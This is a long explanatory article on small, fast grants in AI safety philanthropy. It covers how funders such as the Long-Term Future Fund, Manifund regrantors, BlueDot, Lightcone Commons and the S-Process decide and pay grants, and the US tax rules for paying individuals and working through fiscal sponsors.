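# Small, fast grants in AI safety: how they work, what they cost and what they produce

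## What is a small, fast grant in AI safety, and who makes them?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Philanthropists fund much of it, mostly through large grants to established organisations, but since 2017 a handful of funds have also made small grants to individuals and very small groups. These grants range from roughly $1,000 to $150,000. One person or a few people review a short application and try to decide within days or weeks.

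One example is an October 2023 grant to Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Long had just finished a fellowship and was spending almost half his working time on press requests, podcasts, job hunting and funding applications. In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, he asked for five weeks' salary so that he could write a research strategy and do empirical work instead. Joel Becker, who had a budget for such grants from a charity named Manifund, based the amount on the time he wanted to free up for Long, which was 20 hours a week for five weeks. He rounded the 100 hours up to 120 to cover underestimates and professional expenses, and at $60 an hour the total was $7,200.

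Becker published his doubts along with the grant. He thought that Long did not, in some sense, need the money, and that he could redirect only a fraction of Long's time. On AI consciousness he called himself "extremely out-of-my-depth" and said he was relying on Long to be a sensible expert. He also disclosed that the two had been housemates for a couple of months that year, which was how he found the opportunity. Many research agencies would treat that as a reason for Becker to step aside, but small grantmakers often find leads through people they know. Manifund encourages such "local" grants, which people find in their own networks before the big funders have heard of them.

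### Who applies, and what the money buys

The applicants are mostly people whom the usual funding channels miss, such as researchers with no university or company post, people changing careers, groups of two or three with a project, and organisations too new to have a track record. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* is a public ledger of such grants, and its 2025 cycle (April 2025 to June 2026) has 146 entries worth about $2.0 million. A student got $900 to present work at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and someone else got $600 to show a poster in Tokyo. A $32,000 grant covered three months of a career change into AI safety research and software engineering. Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, received $150,000 in bridge funding to support it until its next large grant. The total also includes grants for work other than safety research, such as $10,000 for an AI safety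 musical and $5,000 for a project on eligibility for organ donation.

The average grant in that cycle was about $14,000, but about half of the grants were for $5,000 or less, and four grants of $100,000 or more accounted for roughly a quarter of the money. Grant size also affects how much review is worthwhile. Careful review of a $900 conference trip would probably cost more than the mistake it might prevent, but that is much less obvious when the grant is $32,000 and involves three months of somebody's career.

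Small grants often cover living costs and time. *Rapid Grants*, a programme of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, pays for those as well as compute (processing time for training or testing AI models), software tools, venues, travel and fieldwork. Applicants do not always have to show that they would be stuck without the money. For its *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot instead asks what the funding would change, such as whether a person could start sooner or work full-time. Becker reasoned similarly about Long. This test is looser than requiring proof of need and leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

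### Light review, regrantors and hits

This way of deciding is called light review. One or a few evaluators decide from a short application, without a panel or written reviews from outside experts. An evaluator is anyone who judges applications and recommends or decides grants, and funds often call their own evaluators fund managers. One evaluator can be responsible for a large grant. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021), a payout report, groups grants by the fund manager who evaluated them, and they include $305,000 for a summer research fellowship. A regrantor, such as Becker, is a person to whom donors give a budget to grant on his or her own judgement.

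A "fast" grant may still take time to arrive, because turnaround time covers only the period from application to decision, not the wait for payment. Many small funders take rolling applications, which people can submit at any time, while other funders hold rounds with deadlines. Some grants are paid through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and passes on money for a person or project without charitable status.

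These grants follow an approach funders call hits-based giving, which means funding many projects in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the cost of the rest. EA Funds runs several donor-supported funds within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. It tells donors to expect most of its early-stage AI grants to return little or nothing. Suppose a fund makes a hundred grants of $40,000 and 97 of them come to nothing. The fund has spent $4 million, so the other three must be worth an average of more than $1.3 million each for it to break even. A good portfolio and a bad one can look alike for years, because both consist mostly of failures until a hit arrives.

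### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

For most of this history the central funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds. It began in 2017, when few others made grants for AI safety. Its remit covered anything likely to affect humanity's long-run future, but in its last few years it dealt mostly with AI. By the end it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Manifund added a second model in 2023 with its regrantors. By mid-2026 they had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. Thirteen of them gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

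The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026 because its fund managers decided to stop, though it still had money and applicants. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gave his reasons in the closing announcement and warned that his colleagues might not share all of them. One was that other grantmakers had partly filled the gap, with high-volume programmes for technical research, career changes and policy. Another was that the LTFF's part-time grantmakers now had other work that seemed more valuable to them. The fund had relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, because Parikh thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about the field.

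Parikh also thought it was more compelling to improve the field's ability to notice and act on important, underrated considerations than to add more hours of evaluators' time. Much of the field believes it needs those hours to spend the philanthropic money it expects from employees of AI companies, but he doubted this. A meaningful share of the grants he was keenest on, such as grants to individuals or companies, were also legally complex for CEA, and he had begun to limit what he would consider because of that. He called this a reasonable trade for CEA to make, though not one he wanted to make himself.

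Parikh opposed having EA Funds hire a new team under the LTFF's name. He reasoned that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team would start with a reputation it had not earned. The managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, to distribute mainly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons. The rest went to seed a successor.

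### The Transformative AI Fund

That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched at the same time with about $1 million. This would pay for about two dozen grants of the LTFF's average size, so the fund has to raise more before it can replace the LTFF. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full-time, and an associate will join him. Grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project can apply.

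EA Funds argues that the fund is needed because AI safety has too few organisations able to absorb money by hiring people and running projects. The field has built many courses and fellowships to train people but much less to help them found organisations. How many people try depends partly on how hard it is, and for most it means months of uncertain fundraising when they could take a safe job instead. A first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot runs. Nan Ransohoff's essay *The third wave of American philanthropy* estimates that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended giving. EA Funds bases its timing on this estimate. Since organisations take time to build, it wants to seed them before that money arrives.

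The weak point is the forecast, because nobody knows how much of this money will appear or when. EA Funds also argues, independently of the forecast, that new projects will start small whether or not the money comes, and that an open call finds projects no funder would have thought to ask for.

The old and new teams give nearly opposite answers about who should evaluate grants. Parikh preferred practitioners who make grants on the side, and Manifund agrees, arguing that specialists notice opportunities in their own networks that a professional grantmaker would miss. EA Funds is relying on full-time staff. Its main precedent is its own Animal Welfare Fund, which it thinks did well mainly because the fund's head moved into a full-time role and hired a strong team. But by doing well it means having an ambitious strategy and raising a lot of money, which is decent evidence that full-time staff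 can build up a fund but weak evidence that they choose better AI projects. The new fund has declined to publish target response times until it is confident in them, and has promised a first quarterly report with such figures before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's donation page *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the new fund as one that donors can support, but Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the fund, so it does not recommend it.

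### Who makes small grants now

BlueDot has made more grants than any other funder. When it published *We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants* earlier in 2026, it had just raised the programme's maximum grant to $10,000. By late 2026 the maximum was $20,000, and the programme had made 1,362 grants totalling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. That is more grants than the LTFF made in nine years, for about an eighth of the money, though some of BlueDot's grants go to biosecurity, and members of its own community are more likely to be funded. BlueDot's *Grants* also lists three larger programmes, for career changes, media work and new organisations.

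Manifund was still raising money for its 2026 regrantors. Its *Who we'd like as regrantors* proposed budgets of $50,000 each if Manifund could raise $2 million. Manifund also handles payments for other funders. One is Leo Gao, an AI researcher who wanted to give away $10,000 at a time to unusual ideas and launched his programme on the day he drafted it. Manifund reported ten grants by mid-2026, and its *Find funding, fast* lists his deadline as rolling. It also supports a $1 million round by grantmaking.ai, a new group that wants a public directory of AI safety projects seeking money.

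The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes mostly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, works mainly through large rounds but also makes quick grants. So does Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka, an LTFF fund manager, described in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Both use the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects, funders choose which evaluators to follow, and software splits the cost among the funders. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round, with recommendations due by 22 October 2026.

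JueYan Zhang has run the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from many donors, since September 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. The fund has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* lists 46 of the projects, at about $100,000 each. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, takes applications from individuals for work that builds the field's capacity, such as training and mentorship. It makes most of these decisions within three months, according to *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*.

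| Funder | Size of grant | Who decides | Stated speed | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds) | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | Full-time staff | No figure yet | Always |
| Rapid Grants (BlueDot) | Up to $20,000 | BlueDot | Decision in about 5 days | Always |
| Career Transition Grants (BlueDot) | $20,000–$200,000 | BlueDot | No figure | Always |
| Seed and Media Grants (BlueDot) | $20,000–$200,000 | BlueDot | Decision in about 4 weeks | Always |
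| Regranting (Manifund) | Mostly $5,000–$50,000 | One regrantor | Under a week from recommendation to payment, when needed | 2026 programme still raising money |
| Microgrants (Manifund) | $10,000 | Leo Gao | No figure | Rolling |
| grantmaking.ai (Manifund) | $1 million for the whole round | Three Manifund regrantors as first reviewers | No figure | First round in mid-2026 |
| Speculation grants (SFF) | No figure | One person with a budget | Most payments within a month of approval | Rolling, but non-profit projects need charity status or a fiscal sponsor |
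| *Lightcone Commons* | No fixed size | Funders, with advice from evaluators | A round every 3 months; direct grants at once | Rolling, individuals included |
| AISTOF | About $100,000 on average, for projects on Manifund | Zhang's fund | Built for speed, no figure | No open call in early 2026 |
| Capacity-building grants (Coefficient Giving) | No figure | Staff | Most decisions within 3 months | Rolling |

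The funders report these speeds themselves and measure different periods, so applicants can't compare the figures directly to learn when the money will arrive. BlueDot counts the days to a decision. Manifund counts from the regrantor's recommendation to the money's arrival, which excludes the time the regrantor took to decide. SFF's month begins only after somebody has approved the request.

All of this is tiny beside the grantmaking of Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025). Its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said it expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main funding partner, Good Ventures. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that commitments for technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million,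 about ten times what the LTFF gave away in its whole existence.

Large funders can now be quick too, although EA Funds justifies its niche partly by saying that institutional funders can rarely reply within weeks. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, and its typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator. But large funders still tend to make larger grants. *Request for Proposals* records that Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year. Longview, another large grantmaker, rarely considers anything under $200,000. Every grant takes some hours to evaluate, and an evaluator directs far less money per hour on a $25,000 pilot than on a $20 million expansion.

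## How can a decision be made in days or weeks?

A funder that decides within days has usually chosen in advance whose judgement to trust. Manifund considers choosing who gets a budget the most important decision that it and its donors make, because each regrantor can then decide alone. Funders who want several people to compare many projects have to gather the applications first, so applicants wait for a deadline and then for everyone to finish reading. Some newer funders combine the two approaches, giving out most of the money in a slow round and letting a few people make grants immediately.

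### Funds with part-time fund managers

At the LTFF, the part-time fund manager who evaluated an application shared the decision with other managers. As of 2023, the managers scored proposals and funded those with a high enough average, so a colleague with strong doubts could block a grant by giving it a low score.

A second opinion, such as the one extra sign-off that Coefficient Giving typically requires, can be quick if the second person is free. Fixed deadlines can add a much longer wait. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* has four deadlines a year. Staff check proposals for fit and quality, send the strong ones to technical advisers, and aim to decide within eight weeks of the deadline. Somebody who applies on 30 June waits about eight weeks, but somebody who applies on 1 July waits about 21 for the same review, because the eight weeks run from the next deadline.

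### Regranting

In regranting, one person decides whether a project is worth the money. In 2025 Manifund gave each regrantor a budget of $100,000 or more. It argues that people will back more speculative projects when they decide alone and take personal responsibility than when a committee has to agree. It would like regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to potential grantees and writing up grants. At five hours a month, the 13 people who gave away $2 million in the 2025 programme would have spent roughly six hours per grant, though presumably much longer on a $150,000 grant than on a $600 poster trip.

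For example, Joel Becker recommended a $7,200 grant to Robert Long on his own judgement. Long was preparing to ask for a desk, access to AI models and very little engineering time for his research, but was unsure whether he should ask at all. According to Manifund's review of its early grants, Becker thought it preposterous that one of the world's top experts on AI consciousness was in this position.

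After a regrantor recommends a grant, Manifund's staff check that the project is genuine, is legal and fits the charity's mission. This is the main point at which someone other than the regrantor can stop the grant. If the staff approve it, the money goes into the recipient's account on Manifund's website, and the recipient withdraws it.

Manifund's claim of less than a week covers only the steps after the recommendation. When Manifund launched the programme in 2023, it expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation, which is closer to the wait a recipient would experience.

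A regrantor can also offer money to a promising person straight away, without an application, and the person can rely on the offer because the budget already exists. But this is fast only for projects that a regrantor wants to fund. Anyone can post a project on Manifund's website, but a stranger first has to get the attention of a regrantor, who may have only a few hours a month for this. If one regrantor declines, others can still fund the project, and several can share a larger grant. In August 2023, four regrantors together provided the first $143,000 for Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation.

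Nobody else weighs the merits of each project, so a lot depends on how Manifund picks the people who make the grants. It looks for taste, hustle and "dealflow", which means coming across good opportunities. In 2025 it mostly avoided people who already made grants, because they had other ways to fund a project they liked. For 2026, Manifund wants to invite some professional grantmakers too, since they come across projects that are too small or too weird for their employers.

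Manifund also wants more regrantors who work at AI companies, and hopes they will pay for part of their own budgets. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* extends the offer to anyone who has a significant amount to donate and wants to make the decisions personally. These donors are their own regrantors, so they don't need to delegate the decisions, and Manifund only handles the grants.

### How the S-Process splits the cost

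A regrantor who likes a project can simply pay for it. But when several funders like the same project, each has a reason to wait, because if the others pay first, it can keep its own money for projects nobody else supports. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* contrasts this with investing, where people want to be first because the earliest investors get the most equity for their money. If all the funders wait, the project is delayed, and if they all pay without talking to each other, it gets more than any of them intended.

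The S-Process is meant to solve this. The S stands for "simulation", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), because evaluators and funders can simulate many ways of delegating the money. SFF and Lightcone Commons differ in some details, but the procedure on Lightcone Commons goes roughly like this:

1. Each evaluator puts the projects in a funding order. An evaluator might want to give project X its first $50,000, then divide further money between X and Y until both are only as good as Z, and so on until the money runs out. SFF's evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, express this with a marginal value function, a curve for each project showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding.
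2. Each funder makes a similar list, which can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder who trusts Alice most can put money behind her recommendations until they are only as good as Bob's, and then fund both.
3. The software looks for overlaps. Where two funders would both pay for the same part of a project, they split it in proportion to their total budgets.
4. The money that each funder saves goes to the next items on its list. This can create new overlaps, so the software calculates again.
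5. The funders look at the result and can change their lists, change their budgets or leave. If one of them changes something, the others can respond. The round ends when every remaining funder has approved its final allocation, and a funder who then fails to pay within two months may never take part again.

Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme that used an earlier version, handled the fourth step with refunds. If four evaluators had each recommended the same $1,000 for an organisation, each got $750 back and put it towards their next choice. The software repeated this until the refunds were close to zero.

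Suppose funder A has $3 million to give and would give a project up to $100,000. Funder B has only $1 million but likes the project more and would give it up to $150,000. Both want to pay for the first $100,000, so they split it three to one, in proportion to their budgets. Only B wants to pay for the next $50,000, so B covers all of it.

| Part of the grant | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
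| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total of $150,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

The project gets the $150,000 that its keenest supporter wanted. If the funders had acted separately, they might have given it $250,000 in total. A now has $25,000 left for its next choice, and B has $75,000. If A dropped out, B's share would rise to the full $150,000, but B would see that before agreeing to anything. A cannot stop B from paying the last $50,000, because Lightcone Commons gives nobody a veto over other people's grants.

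The split can be very uneven. *Lightcone Commons* gives a tentative list of funders for the first round, whose contributions total about $24 million, with $10 million from Jaan Tallinn and about $100,000 from the smallest funder. If they had all wanted to fund the same $100,000 project, Tallinn would have paid about $41,000 and the smallest funder about $400.

The rule gives A a reason to cheat. If A leaves the project off its list and B pays the whole $150,000, A saves $75,000 and the project loses nothing. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) accepts that people can game the procedure somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. Zvi writes a newsletter on AI and has been an evaluator for SFF four times. He credits SFF with getting participants to play honestly and shutting out those who don't, and thinks Lightcone Commons will have to do the same. That may be harder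 on a platform where funders come and go and don't all know each other.

### Who saves time, and who doesn't

The S-Process saves funders a lot of time. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator can reach a decision in two or three hours. Choosing among unfamiliar evaluators takes about 10 hours, and assessing the projects directly takes about 50.

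The evaluators take on most of the work instead. Habryka tells new ones to expect at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 in each quarterly round. At SFF, evaluators now have more work than time. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) put SFF's 2026 round at $20–40 million, with six evaluators on the main track and three on each of two specialised tracks. More than 200 applications remained after a first filter, according to Zvi, and SFF nominally asked each evaluator for 30 hours. Divided equally, that would be less than nine minutes per application.

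Zvi already knew many of the applicants and has consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times that, but he still felt short of time. He partly blames a procedure that made evaluators deal with every application more than once.

Lightcone Commons dropped the requirement that evaluators look at every application. They can stick to the subjects they know, and Zvi plans to skip most applications outside his areas. A screening team reads each application when it arrives and adds tags, ratings of one to five stars and a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. This should save evaluators time, but it gives the screeners some influence over the outcome, because an evaluator may never open an application with one star.

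### Speculation grants

The S-Process can't produce a final decision until the evaluators and funders have made their lists, which takes weeks or months. With a speculation grant, a grantor pays immediately from a budget provided by one or more of the funders. The grantor gets the money back if the round later funds the same project.

Suppose a researcher needs $10,000 in September, but the next funding round won't be decided until January. A grantor pays the $10,000 immediately. In January, the project wins $40,000 in the round. The first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget, and the researcher gets the other $30,000. The project receives the same $40,000 it would have without the grantor, but a quarter of it arrives four months earlier.

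If the round allocates only $6,000, all of it goes to the grantor, whose budget ends up $4,000 smaller. If the round allocates nothing, the budget shrinks by $10,000. In both cases the researcher has already received the $10,000. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the total of such shortfalls in the 2025 round at $590,000.

This is why a grantor can act early. The grantor only has to judge that the project will probably get at least $10,000 in the round, and can leave the decision on whether it deserves $40,000 until then. A grantor who is right gets the money back and can grant it again. Somebody who starts with $100,000, recovers 80% on average and keeps granting what comes back can make $500,000 of early grants in the long run ($100,000 divided by 0.2). At a 50% recovery rate, the total is $200,000.

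The drawback is that grantors do best by predicting what other evaluators will like. Projects that only the grantor believes in cost grantors the most to support, even though an independent grantor would be most useful there. Lightcone Commons encourages funders to reduce this problem by partly repaying grants that almost made the cut and by giving more money to grantors whose choices later look highly impactful. Neither measure helps much when the round firmly rejects a project, unless somebody changes their mind later.

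SFF also uses speculation grants as a filter. An application normally needs one before evaluators will consider it on the same basis as the others. An evaluator can let in an application without one, but then has to evaluate it. So a quick judgement by one person largely determines which applications get the slower, more careful review. Lightcone Commons has also removed this requirement.

### Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

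Lightspeed Grants used one application for both the fast route and the slow one. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, launched the programme in 2023 with $5 million for requests between $5,000 and $5 million. Applicants gave basic information and a very rough budget, which Lightspeed expected to take one to two hours. It held weekly calls where nervous applicants could fill in the form and ask questions. About five evaluators would then decide within 60 days.

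Applicants who couldn't wait that long could tick a box to get a response within 14 days. SFF's speculation grantors would look at these applications and could fund them immediately from their existing budgets. Habryka was fairly confident about the 14 days, but warned that meeting the deadline might mean rejecting a lot of people. More than 200 applicants ticked the box. At the end of July, Lightspeed told them that early grants had ended and that any grant would now come through the full round, with decisions expected in mid-August.

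Lightcone Commons asks for even less. Applicants must say what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, and provide some logistical details. They can edit their answers after submitting them. By default, funders, evaluators and grantors can read an application and show it to outside references, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. The platform has also imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and evaluators can recommend projects that never applied. A recommended grant can still fail the final checks before payment, but Habryka expects this to be very rare.

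The application form takes minutes to fill in, but a decision takes months. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026. Recommendations were due around 23 October, with payment normally within another month. Someone who applied the day before the deadline could therefore expect a decision in two months and the money in three. An applicant who missed the deadline by a day went into the next round, with recommendations due around 23 January 2027, and could wait five months for a decision and six for the money.

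By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided and had published a report on what it funded. The decisions therefore came at most about three weeks after the target date and about 12 weeks after applications closed.

Habryka closed applications early because a fixed pool made the first round easier to start. He hopes to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thinks would cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. That looks tight, because if applications arrive evenly, people will wait about two weeks on average for a round to close, which leaves at most about a week to reach a decision. Returning evaluators might manage this because they only have to update an existing list, but a complicated project from an unknown team would probably need longer.

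Until then, the fast route is a speculation grant, which Lightcone Commons calls a direct grant. Each funder can review these grants personally, have the platform's staff go through a simple checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible. Direct grants were limited in the first round, but in later rounds Habryka wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

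### Very small grants

A round like this would take too much evaluator time for the smallest grants. BlueDot's Rapid Grants average about $3,200. If 10 evaluators each spent half an hour on an application, their five hours would cost $500 at $100 an hour, or about 16% of the average grant, not counting time spent on rejected applications. BlueDot's target of about five days also leaves little time for such a round, although a reviewer may already know something about the work of applicants from BlueDot's own community.

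The grantmaking.ai round aimed for a similar pace with larger grants and applicants whom the reviewers might never have met. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 per grant, and applicants did not need a legal entity. The three named reviewers had all been Manifund regrantors: Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research firm Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster. The round opened on 29 June 2026, with priority review for anyone who applied by 13 July. The organisers aimed to make all decisions by 28 July, so people who met the priority deadline could expect an answer within two to four weeks, depending on when they applied.

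The organisers put speed first because they think large funders take months and struggle to evaluate small grants at a reasonable cost. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, they said they would aim to give away about $1 million a month on a rolling basis if the first round went well. They set aside $100,000 of the first million as regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on other people's applications. The remaining $900,000 would pay for between 18 and 180 grants.

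The comments are possible because most of each application is public. A reviewer who doesn't know an applicant can learn from somebody who does, and the next funder can read the same comments instead of starting again. One reader of the announcement pointed out that reviewers might give too much weight to the first few comments or to names they recognise, and suggested collecting reviewers' first impressions privately and comparing them with their views after the discussion. The organisers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another, but decided against it for the first round.

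The form also lets applicants set a minimum grant for projects that need a certain amount to happen. One volunteer said that $5,000 would be of little use, because only enough money to leave a full-time job would make a difference. The organisers advised setting the amount needed to leave the job as the minimum. An applicant who needs $30,000 for six months of work then gets either $30,000 or nothing, so no funder pays for part of a project that can't go ahead.

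Recipients also have to post public updates every quarter, and applicants have to report any other funding they receive while the round is open, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026). Reporting other funding helps reviewers avoid paying for something another funder has already covered. The S-Process software does this automatically for funders in the same round, but grantmaking.ai relies on applicants to keep their pages up to date.

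## How does the money reach a person without an institution, and what does handling it cost?

Paying a grant is fairly simple when the recipient is a university or a registered charity, which has an accounts department and a legal duty to spend money on its stated purposes. An individual has neither, so the funder has to do part of an institution's job or find somebody else to do it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs the ACX Grants programme, learned this when he paid the winners of his first round in 2021. "Sending money is terrible," he wrote, in a passage that Manifund quotes to potential donors. He had Manifund handle the payments in later rounds.

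### From recommendation to bank account

Manifund's grants come from Manifold for Charity, a US charity with 501(c)(3) status, which means it is exempt from federal income tax and donors can deduct their gifts to it. According to its *Process for selecting grantees*, the recipient signs a standard agreement after the recommendation, and the staff make their checks last.

The recipient signs Manifund's *Grant Agreement* before the charity has decided whether to pay. In it, the recipient accepts that the charity has only received a recommendation and may still refuse. The charity has to keep a real power to refuse because donors can lose their tax deductions if it merely passes on their money.

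Manifund's staff read the proposal to check that the work is charitable and look the recipient up online. For grants above about $10,000, they also rely on the regrantor or donor, who usually knows more about the recipient. Manifund has admitted that it could miss a false claim to a Yale degree, especially on a small grant. Proposals are public, so strangers can raise concerns too, and after about 160 grants Manifund had paused two because of such concerns. US sanctions law also forbids payments to certain people and organisations, so a funder has to know who will receive the money.

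The agreement itself puts most of the duties on the recipient, who must:

- spend the money only on the agreed project, and get written consent before changing it substantially
- stay out of election campaigns and, in almost all cases, lobbying
- send a progress report every six months if the charity asks, and a final report
- return whatever is left at the end
- make the published results of the work available to the public.

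The charity can demand its money back if the recipient misuses it. If the work is just going badly, the charity can reclaim only what the recipient has not yet spent. The recipient also agrees to cover any losses the charity suffers from legal claims over the project, which is a heavy obligation for someone with a $5,000 grant and no lawyer.

Payments abroad add bank charges and currency conversion costs, which Manifund takes out of the grant. In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka warned that he had found it nearly impossible to send grants to Russia or India. An applicant in India replied that Indian law on foreign contributions exempts payments for services in the ordinary course of business, and asked whether Lightcone Commons could buy research under contract instead. Habryka thought this might be a lot easier and promised to look into it.

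Fund managers at EA Funds only recommend grants. EA Funds said in 2025 that CEA, as the host charity, would then carry out due diligence and check legal compliance. These checks can delay a grant even when the fund managers work quickly. CEA stopped processing new grants in June and July 2025 while it was separating from its parent organisation, Effective Ventures. Fund managers kept evaluating applications, but EA Funds told applicants who had been recommended for a grant by 1 June to complete their paperwork by 10 June or wait until August for payment. After the pause, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, the LTFF gave priority to registered charities and asked everyone else, including individuals, to allow extra time.

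### Why the law treats individuals differently

When one US charity gives money to another, it can usually rely on the recipient's legal status, because the recipient must also spend the money on charitable purposes. An individual has no such status, so the giver must show that the money served a charitable purpose. How much work this takes depends on what kind of organisation the giver is.

Public charities, which typically raise money from many sources, have the most freedom to pay individuals. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has long accepted that they may do so to further their charitable purposes. Under its *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956), charities should record who received the money, how much, for what purpose and how they chose the person. They should also record any relationship between the recipient and the charity's officers, trustees or major donors. A regrantor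 may be none of these, but such records are meant to preserve information like Joel Becker's note that he had been Robert Long's housemate.

Congress later wrote stricter rules for private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* explains that a foundation owes tax on a grant to an individual for travel, study or similar purposes unless the IRS has approved its selection procedure in advance. The grant must also be a scholarship, a prize, or a payment towards something specific, such as writing a report or improving a skill. To get approval, according to the IRS, the foundation has to show that it:

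- chooses people on an objective and non-discriminatory basis
- uses a procedure that is likely to result in the recipients doing the work
- will supervise the grants.

One approval covers later programmes that use much the same procedure, so most of the burden comes at the start. But a foundation that doesn't correct an improper payment in time owes an additional tax equal to the whole payment, according to the IRS's *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*.

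These rules suit a scholarship committee better than a regrantor. In one IRS example, three educators with no connection to a company award 100 scholarships a year to its employees' children, choosing from about 2,000 eligible applicants based on grades, test scores and financial need. A foundation would probably struggle to describe Becker's grant to a former housemate in those terms. It can instead give money to a public charity that makes small grants. This doesn't count as the foundation's own grant to an individual if the foundation names no recipient and the charity chooses independently.

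Many wealthy donors keep their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when the money goes in and later advises the charity on where to send it. *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), part of the United States Code, imposes a 20% tax on the charity for any distribution to an individual, which would be $8,000 on a $40,000 grant. A manager who knowingly agreed to the payment would owe another 5%, or $2,000. The tax doesn't apply to some funds in which a committee outside the donor's control chooses individuals through an approved procedure, but then the donor can't freely pick the person. The account can give to most public charities without the tax.

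| Source of the money | Can it pay an individual? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Yes | A charitable purpose, with records of who got the money and why |
| Private foundation | Yes, with preparation | The IRS must approve the selection procedure first |
| Donor-advised fund | Rarely | A 20% tax applies unless the fund meets a narrow exception |
| Donor's own bank account | Yes | The donor gets no charitable deduction |

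The definition of a donor-advised fund also matters to platforms where donors recommend grants from their own balances. In November 2023, the US Treasury and the IRS proposed rules to clarify who counts as a donor-advisor and which funds the tax covers. In May 2026, the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* still listed the rules as proposed.

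### What a fiscal sponsor does

A fiscal sponsor lets tax-deductible donations reach people without their own charity. Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* names two common arrangements. In comprehensive sponsorship (Model A), the project becomes part of the sponsor, which owns its assets and can employ its staff. In a pre-approved grant relationship (Model C), the project stays separate, and the sponsor raises money for it and pays it out as grants. Small AI safety grants mostly resemble Model C. Manifund's agreement, for example, states that the grant creates no employment relationship.

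The sponsor has to do more than forward the money. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968) allows a charity to fund organisations without charitable status if it keeps control and discretion over the money and has records of how they used it. If a donor earmarks a gift, the IRS can treat it as a gift to the final recipient instead of the charity. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of HR 9721* (2026) cites a 1943 case in which a taxpayer could not deduct payments to a charity because they were to benefit one particular child. Adler & Colvin's *Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012) warns that if a sponsor becomes a "mere conduit", donors could lose their deductions and foundations could find they had not given to a proper public charity.

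In practice, a donor who recommends a grant for a friend's research usually gets it. The grant's legal standing depends on whether the sponsor could have refused and whether its records show that it considered whether to refuse.

Small organisations can find the legal side of grantmaking difficult. In Manifold for Charity's *Legal notes*, an undated working document, Manifund's staff realised that they had to check whether each grant was charitable and also write down the answer. They also considered acting as fiscal sponsor for the LTFF, but worried about keeping all the money in one pot with fairly loose accounting. They felt comfortable taking legal responsibility for their own grants and occasionally falling a bit short, but thought a sponsor should meet a higher standard because its main service is handling the legal work and taking on the liability.

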